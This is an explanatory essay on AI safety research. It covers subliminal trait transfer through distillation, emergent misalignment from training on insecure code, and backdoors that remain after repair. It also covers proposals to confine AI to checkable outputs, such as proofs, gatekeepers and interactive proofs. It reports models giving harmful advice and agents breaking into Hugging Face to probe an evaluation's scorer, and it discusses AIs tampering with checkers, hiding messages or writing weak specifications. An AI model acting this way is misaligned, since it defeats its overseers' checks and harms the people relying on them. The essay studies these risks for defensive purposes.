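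In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues passed one model's preferences, and even its tendency to give harmful answers, to another model through data that looked harmless under every check they tried. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on code that worked but was insecure, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A security check would have caught the insecure code but not the problem with the data in *Subliminal Learning*.

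### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to get a cheaper or more specialised model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original experiment:

1. They instructed a copy of a model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
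2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues used the owl as the favourite animal and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without this training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). Students of a teacher with no favourite animal did not develop the preference, so training on numbers alone does not cause it.

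In a more worrying version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that gave harmful answers because they had trained it on insecure code. MeteoWeb reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and the student model still became harmful. One student model told a user who was tired of her husband, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, which became the headline of Hughes (2026).

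Cloud and colleagues also had the harmful teacher model solve mathematics problems step by step, and kept only the solutions with correct answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that student models trained on such solutions inherited the harmful behaviour too. A filter for correct answers does not constrain the steps or wording the teacher uses to reach them.

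A filter might not stop a teacher model from passing on a preference to its student, even if it held the meaning of every sentence constant. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher with a preference for a certain animal faithfully paraphrased existing texts. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

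### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Write Δ for the change that training made to the teacher's weights. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes a little, measured at the shared starting point. The argument has four steps:

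1. The student still has the starting weights, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ.
2. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by δ = η · Jᵀ(JΔ), where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply matching entries of δ and Δ and add the results. This gives δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖², where ‖JΔ‖² is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative.
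4. Suppose the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step that made it like owls more, so that Δ = −ε∇L, where L is its error on questions about owls and ε is a small positive number. The student's step then changes L by about ∇L · δ = −(δ · Δ)/ε, which is never positive. The student therefore comes to like owls more, or at least no less.

The input affects only J, and the sum of squares cannot be negative for any J, so the result holds whether the student trains on numbers, code or pay calculations.

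A model with two weights shows this on a small scale. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (3, 4). For the input (1, −2), the teacher outputs 3 − 8 = −5 and the student outputs 0. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, one training step moves the student to (−0.05, 0.10). The student's first weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the overall distance between their weights has fallen from 5 to about 4.95.

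The theorem does not guarantee that anything transfers, because JΔ can be zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teacher networks to recognise handwritten digits correctly but to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals. They then trained student networks to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's confusion, while convolutional networks, a common type for images, picked up almost none.

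Zhang and Chen also stress that the theorem covers only the student's first step from the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and J changes along the way. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts. Their network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to copy the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55 percent of real digits, where guessing would give 10 percent.

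On about 78 percent of training steps, copying the teacher also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, the student's accuracy at recognising digits fell to 10 percent, but it copied the teacher's meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the theorem's explanation in a small network, where the researchers knew which trait to look for.

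*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why random noise works better than real pictures in this experiment. Noise affects all parts of the network, so it is more likely to involve the parts that the teacher's training changed.

### Transfer between different models

If the student starts with different weights, it has a different table J′. Each term of the sum in step 3 is then an entry of J′Δ times the matching entry of JΔ. These entries can have opposite signs, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found that traits mostly did not pass between different base models.

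The theorem shows that a shared start is enough for some transfer under its conditions, but later experiments found that it is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many students on numbers from small research models called Pythia and OLMo, then counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

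| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

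The payroll company could therefore greatly reduce the risk by training on data from a different base model, but it could not rule out transfer. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student models worse at ordinary language.

Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can carry part of the signal. They measured how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers, then drew new lists at random using only those frequencies. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In Pythia, then, comparing number frequencies with those of a neutral teacher might reveal a problem. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order matters more in those models.

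### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment added to them. The effect was strongest when the adjustment was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's question. In one test, the student model mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and 12.9 percent when there was none. The original model mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

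Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect can occur without LoRA. Nief and colleagues could not determine whether the effect in GPT-4.1 depends on LoRA, because OpenAI does not give details of its training service.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers one explanation for the uneven results. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar shift. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. Instructions about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not produce a shift that could change the original model's preferences, and preferences for those animals did not transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different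 shifts, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also found that details specific to one set of weights affect transfer. Adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama.

The effect is not limited to lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher to student through eight new kinds of task, with neutral teachers as controls. Results varied by animal. When the task was summarising texts, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while one for giraffes never did. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used students trained on number lists to interpret requests for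 an image generator, which then drew the favoured animal more often.

Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences and fairly small models. They do not show how strongly a harmful trait would pass between copies of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Checking the teacher as well as the data

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the training text and the teacher model only scores how likely each word is, so stricter filters on the text do not stop harm that comes from the teacher. Askin and colleagues found that this method passed harmful behaviour to students more strongly than training on the teacher's own answers did. They conclude that safety depends on the teacher's behaviour as well as the content of the data. They also cite work on models that had learned to cheat for rewards, in which removing the examples of cheating from the training data did not remove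 the harmful behaviour that followed.

For some data, requiring a canonical form, with only one permitted way to write each answer, would keep a teacher's traits from reaching the student. A teacher that loves owls and one that doesn't would then write each pay calculation identically, so the student could not learn a difference between them. The company would also have to choose the questions and make sure the filter discarded the same ones for every teacher. A canonical form can't be used for data in which the teacher explains something in its own words, which is often what makes a teacher useful.

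Changing the training method has had mixed results. Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, which others had reported suppressed transfer in small language models. The method keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training, then gradually loosens that restriction. In the digit experiment, it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55 to 49 percent, because learning sped up again as the restriction weakened. Removing the part of each training step that carries the trait worked, but developers can do that only for traits they already know about.

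Amjith and colleagues instead look for the trait in the weights of a single trained student. Their method identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that did not appear in generated images. The company could run such a check before using the student, but success in identifying favourite animals does not show that the method would recognise a tendency to deceive.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

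Betley and colleagues trained models on data containing a fault that people already know how to look for. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the answer supplied working code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After this training, the models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in unrelated conversations. Askin and colleagues add that such a model can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

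*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two kinds of control model that Betley and colleagues trained, neither of which became broadly harmful. One learned from secure code, which shows that training on code does not cause the harm by itself. The other learned from insecure code in conversations where the user wanted it for a harmless educational purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The second control suggests that the model learns from what the answer implies about whoever gave it. Someone who gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful, unlike someone who slips the same flaw into a stranger's program. *Follow the Gradient* cites another explanation, by Wang and colleagues, that a model can fit such data more easily and more stably by becoming harmful in general than by becoming harmful only in code.

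A security scanner would flag the code in both sets of conversations, although only one set is dangerous to train on. A company that discarded all flagged code would avoid the harm from any flaws the scanner detected, but would lose some useful teaching material. If it instead kept all code that passed functional tests, as is common, many flaws would remain, since AI systems often write insecure code without being asked to. But Betley and colleagues trained models on code that was insecure throughout, and a mixture with occasional accidental flaws may not have the same effect.

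A code scanner also protects only against harmful code, but Askin and colleagues note that bad medical and financial advice can have the same broad effect. In their own experiments, harmful behaviour spread more readily to requests of the same type, such as requests for advice, than to requests on the same subject. Testing a model only on the subject of its training data could therefore miss much of the harm.

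### Which models become harmful

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, one of the models Betley and colleagues had used. Training on insecure code made the model worse on all six tests. Its score worsened most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points, and by 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness.

The effect also appears in some newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Alibaba models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, on the original insecure code and on matching secure code. The insecure code lowered all four models' alignment scores on the eight open-ended questions from the original study.

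Many open-weight models seem to be less affected. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of 12 such models, mostly at the largest sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites a study in which Qwen3-32B gave no harmful answers after training on insecure code. The effect is real but far from universal, so results from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

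### Repairs that leave the behaviour behind a trigger

A developer that discovers the problem late can train the model again on good examples. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers of almost any single type, on almost any single subject, reduced harmful answers to near zero. They tested this with 240 questions that called for the same types of answer as the harmful training data, which included advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries but no code.

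*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such a repair can look more complete than it is. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to only 0.1 percent of the standard questions, and its truthfulness was about normal. But a few harmful answers returned when a system prompt made the questions resemble the original coding examples. The model had in effect acquired a backdoor that nobody planted. Anyone who knows what the model was trained on can easily guess the trigger, unlike a secret 64-bit one, so testers should include questions in the style of the training data.

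Another approach, inoculation prompting, applies the lesson of the educational control. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to produce it when nobody asks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence that people can still bring out the behaviour in models trained this way. In other settings, the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, stopping the training early removed the harmful behaviour from one model but only hid it in another.

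## How much safety comes from limiting AI to checkable outputs

One response to these gaps is to use a powerful AI only for tasks whose results people can check. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm can still get past the check and how much useful work the AI can still do.

### The case for narrow, checkable work

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated narrow AI systems in a written chat that they later published. Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems that people give it. He expected that it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the outside world. As evidence, he cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing aims of its own. He also argued that evolution shaped people to survive and compete for power, whereas developers could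 train an AI on mathematics or science alone. Ngo thought people could question such a system fairly safely and get its help with AI alignment research before anyone built a system able to take over the world.

His argument rested more on how developers would train the AI than on checking its answers. A commenter on the published log proposed the stricter rule of using only solutions that people can verify or test. The commenter also suggested hiding enough facts about the physical world from the AI that it could not plan a takeover.

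In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro rest safety entirely on checking proofs. They argue that people can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it, since no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a complete checker for the formal language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python. They want AI to discover methods and write them as "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and the processors that run AI would carry out only instructions that came with a proof of safety.

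This argument holds even if the AI is trying to deceive its users, as long as the checker is correct. Lean's kernel accepted false proofs in the summer of 2026, but a 300-line checker should be easier to get right. The specification is a bigger problem. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but that specification has to cover everything that runs on the computer. The XZ Utils backdoor was in a compression library, so a proof about OpenSSH's own code would have missed it. The specification would also allow access to someone with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

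### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought a theorem prover might be one of the easier powerful AIs to build safely. Human mathematicians pursue goals, such as when they prove one result to reach another. But he thought an outer program could supply this direction, as in DeepMind's game-playing AI AlphaZero, while the trained part learned a great many shallow patterns. He wrote that he would switch to working on theorem provers at once if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world. He added that he did not know how to build even this AI without killing everybody.

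Yudkowsky objected that no such theorem seems to exist. He expected that within three months to two years of the first AI that could be scaled up to world-ending power, too many groups would have one. Somebody, he thought, would have to use an early system for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop the rest. So whenever Ngo suggested a way to weaken the AI, Yudkowsky asked what it could still do, since a safe AI that was too weak for a pivotal act would not solve the problem.

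In Ngo and Yudkowsky's later exchange, he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He was less comfortable with one that designs molecular machines, which he thought could lead to a pivotal act.

He also gave reasons why science is more dangerous than theorem proving. A program can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It may also have to design experiments, which means planning actions based on their consequences.

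Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that it makes no obvious difference whether a DNA sequence goes straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email first. He is right if the person cannot tell what the sequence does. His objection is weaker against a program that rejects every output without a proof, which may be why he was more hopeful about theorems.

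Much of the disagreement is about what counts as useful. Ngo mentioned more modest goals, such as evidence of danger strong enough to persuade world leaders to slow AI development, or monitoring that would let the United States and China cooperate. Yudkowsky's standard excludes almost everything people buy software for, including a verified payroll program, and it would also exclude a cure for a common disease.

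### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson criticised proposals like Tegmark and Omohundro's in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that formal verification works by deduction within a system of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI acting in the real world. Requiring a proof of safety before a DNA synthesis machine runs, for example, would take a formal description of what each molecule does inside a human body.

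Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusions. He replied that engineers can design new systems to make proofs possible, so they do not have to verify whatever already exists. He also argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity already give physicists a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are writing such models in Lean. He cited experts who expected AI systems to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026.

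That forecast looks good, given what AI systems have since proved about compression software and in research mathematics. The reply about physics is weaker, because knowing the equations for particles does not let anyone calculate what a new virus would do to a patient, and a better theorem prover cannot supply the missing biology.

The same difficulty arises in software. Proving that a program never harms another program on the internet requires describing all those other programs, including their undiscovered bugs. Proving what a program does when strangers send it arbitrary messages is much easier, because the proof requires only the program and a description of what the strangers can do. Omohundro said his focus was securing infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is mostly this easier kind of work.

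### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

The largest test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), relied on a "gatekeeper", a checking system that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The programme was meant to show that this can work in businesses where mistakes are dangerous, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

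In the revised *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for abandoning that plan. General AI models improved faster than the programme had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

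David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, explained the first reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to expect ordinary progress to soon provide many of the abilities the specialised models were meant to have. He thought he would more likely than not have turned down every team that applied to build them.

The programme never tested a gatekeeper at scale, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. It does matter for safety, because the first plan was meant to restrict how everyone uses powerful AI, while the second protects particular systems without restricting how other people use AI.

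Ammann also writes that as AI systems write more of the proofs, the new plan depends increasingly on trusting the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that help people write and audit them. She says nobody should have to trust the AI blindly, but how much it can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An untrustworthy AI could refuse difficult tasks or suggest a weak specification.

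### From a single bit to open-ended advice

The table arranges outputs from narrow to wide. It assumes that the AI is isolated and can affect people only through the output.

| Output | Unmeasured harm that remains | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| One bit on a preset question, without proof | The answer may be false, and chosen to serve the AI | Choices where a wrong answer is cheap or soon shows |
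| One bit backed by a proof that a program checks and then discards | The AI can choose which questions to leave unanswered, and the proof file may exploit a bug in the checker | Settling a known conjecture, or confirming that a design meets a requirement |
| A canonical answer, with only one acceptable form | The answer may be dangerous to know, and delays or refusals can carry a message | Factoring, sorting, finding the cheapest schedule under a fixed rule for ties |
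| A program for a specification written by people | Anything the specification omits, such as side channels, copies sent elsewhere or messages in the code | Firewalls, compilers, compression libraries |
| A program for a specification written by an AI | All of the above, and the specification may be weak or misleading on purpose | Large systems that nobody has time to specify, if people audit the specification |
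| Open-ended advice | Selective truths, persuasion, hidden messages and designs with traps | Working out what to build, prove or ask |

The number of bits in an output is an imperfect guide to its danger. An unproved bit is the smallest output in the table, but Bob, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue on the provability oracle, refuses to trust one. A proof makes that bit trustworthy if somebody can state the question formally, but the checker then has to process a large untrusted file. A canonical answer can run to thousands of digits with no room for a hidden message and still let whoever reads it decrypt a bank's messages.

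In practice, the largest difference in safety may be between programs checked against a specification that people wrote and programs checked against one that an AI wrote. People who write a specification can at least list what they care about and check that the specification covers it. An AI that writes one can leave something out on purpose, and current models often leave things out by mistake.

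### Proof by questioning

A variant of the design that lets out only one bit can settle more questions. A small program questions the AI, using random numbers the AI cannot predict, instead of checking a finished proof. It then outputs 1 or 0 and erases the conversation. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this kind of questioning, called an interactive proof, in 1985.

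Suppose a company wants to know whether any input triggers a forbidden action in a small program that reads 200 bits. There are 2^200 possible inputs, too many to try, and there may be no written proof short enough to check. The company can translate the question into a polynomial g(x_1, …, x_n) that equals 1 for an input that triggers the action and 0 for any other. If the AI is right that no input does, g adds up to 0 over all inputs. The questioning, known as the sum-check protocol, goes like this:

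1. The AI sends a polynomial p(X), which it claims is the sum of g(X, x_2, …, x_n) over all values of the remaining bits.
2. The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r_1 and asks the AI to show that g(r_1, x_2, …, x_n) adds up to p(r_1).
3. They repeat this for each remaining bit. By the end, a random number has replaced every bit, and the checker calculates g(r_1, …, r_n) for itself.

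For example, a program with two input bits might misbehave only if both are 1, so that g = x_1 · x_2. The true total is 1, but a dishonest AI claims 0. It has to send a polynomial with p(0) + p(1) = 0, and sends one that is always 0. The checker picks 17. The AI must now claim that 17 · x_2 adds up to 0 over the two values of x_2, when the correct sum is 17. It sends 0 again, and the checker picks 5. The checker calculates that 17 × 5 is 85, not 0, and rejects the claim.

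A cleverer lie succeeds only if one of the random numbers happens to be a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. With n bits and random numbers between 0 and q − 1, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most

n · d / q

All arithmetic is modulo a prime q larger than 2^n, so a positive count cannot wrap around to 0. For 200 bits and degree 100, the chance is less than one in 10^55.

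In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that questioning of this kind can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. That includes many questions about all inputs to a program or all moves in a game, which have no known short proofs. The checker needs little computation, and people still receive only one bit.

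The practical gain is probably smaller than the theoretical one. The AI has to know the sums to answer honestly, and no machine can add up 2^200 terms one by one. It needs a shortcut based on the structure of the program, and an AI that understands the shortcut can often write an ordinary proof instead. The company also has to generate the random numbers safely. If it used Dual_EC_DRBG, someone who knew the trapdoor could predict the questions and make any claim pass the check, even a false one.

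### Narrow outputs that are worth a great deal

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, every step that makes the AI safer also makes it less useful. This tradeoff is common, but the number of bits in an answer doesn't determine its value.

Suppose an electricity company thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a hole in the software protecting its network. An attack through the hole would cost £1 billion. Replacing the software with a version known to be sound costs £10 million, which is less than the expected loss of £50 million, so without more information the company should replace it. If an AI could prove whether the hole exists, there would be a 95 percent chance that the company could keep its software and save the £10 million, so this one-bit answer has an expected value of £9.5 million.

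Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was the firewall, a program that decides which network messages get through. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. For a firewall between two known sites, the core of the specification is short. A message should pass if it carries a valid signature from the other site and has not arrived before, and be dropped otherwise. Each message then has exactly one correct decision, so a proof that the firewall meets the specification rules out both triggers and hidden messages in its decisions. The specification still has to cover running time and stolen signing keys.

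Some evidence suggests that software like this resists attack. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. If AI systems write such proofs, more organisations can afford them, and the output stays as narrow as before. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build such components in eight-week sprints, with clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. Ammann is targeting applications whose benefits could eventually reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

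Limiting AI to checkable outputs gives up little in these cases because people already know what they want and can write it down. It gives up a lot when the hard part is finding the right question, which is Bob's complaint about his own research. A verified firewall would not satisfy Yudkowsky either, since it would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. It would make it harder for such an AI to do some of its damage, which is what ARIA now hopes to achieve.

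### Harm before anything is checked

Checking an AI's output can miss damage the AI did before delivering it. An AI working on a proof might break out of the computer it runs on, take over other machines to get more computing power, or tamper with the checker, and still deliver a valid proof.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

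A stricter check can make this worse if it gives an AI more reason to attack the checker. In a related exchange, Ngo hoped to train systems that would spend 99 percent of their time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs molecular machines and spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. Checking only the finished design might not reveal what the AI did with that 1 percent of its time.

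Checking an AI's output doesn't prevent harm while the AI is working, so that protection has to come from other measures. Developers can run the AI on machines without a network connection, limit its computing power and monitor what it does. These restrictions suit theorem proving, because a prover needs no access to the internet, people or laboratory equipment. An agent that repairs software on a live network needs much more access. Many checkable tasks can be done in isolation, which can make them safer regardless of the check. The isolation has to begin during training, since a capable model can act then too.

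### Abilities that remain when use is restricted

A rule about what people may ask an AI does not change what the AI is able to do. Yudkowsky compared this to a system built to drive only red cars, which could use what it learned to drive blue ones almost as well. Even if developers train a very capable prover and ask it only for proofs, a thief who copies its weights or a later manager under time pressure can ask it for something else.

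He applied the same reasoning to a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. He accepted that it would be noticeably less dangerous than an AI that acts by itself. But if someone describes the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, it produces a plan for the real world, which one more line of code could carry out.

Ngo replied that abilities depend on training. An AI that never benefits from remembering things for weeks may not learn to, and it would then lose track of any long plan. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits might help, but expected the simplest solutions found by training to generalise further than the AI's developers intended.

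Later developments give each of them some support. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, resembles what both men described. It combines a language model with a search like AlphaZero's to prove formal statements in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean, and nobody has reported any sign that it has goals in the outside world. But Claude, which proved the theorems about lean-zip, is a general-purpose model. With different instructions, another Claude agent spent hours attacking the same library. In that case, one set of weights could both prove software correct and look for ways to break it.

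Developers currently find it convenient to get their provers by training general models, and Safeguarded AI made the same choice when it stopped funding specialised provers. This doesn't show that a strong prover must be good at everything else, or that it will have goals of its own.

Tegmark and Omohundro would use hardware to deal with the remaining abilities. If every powerful processor ran only code that came with a proof of compliance, stolen weights would be useless for forbidden tasks. That would require a standard that all manufacturers follow and a formal definition of the forbidden tasks. Until both exist, a developer that limits itself to checkable outputs protects people only from its own use of the AI, and still has to guard the weights against misuse by others.
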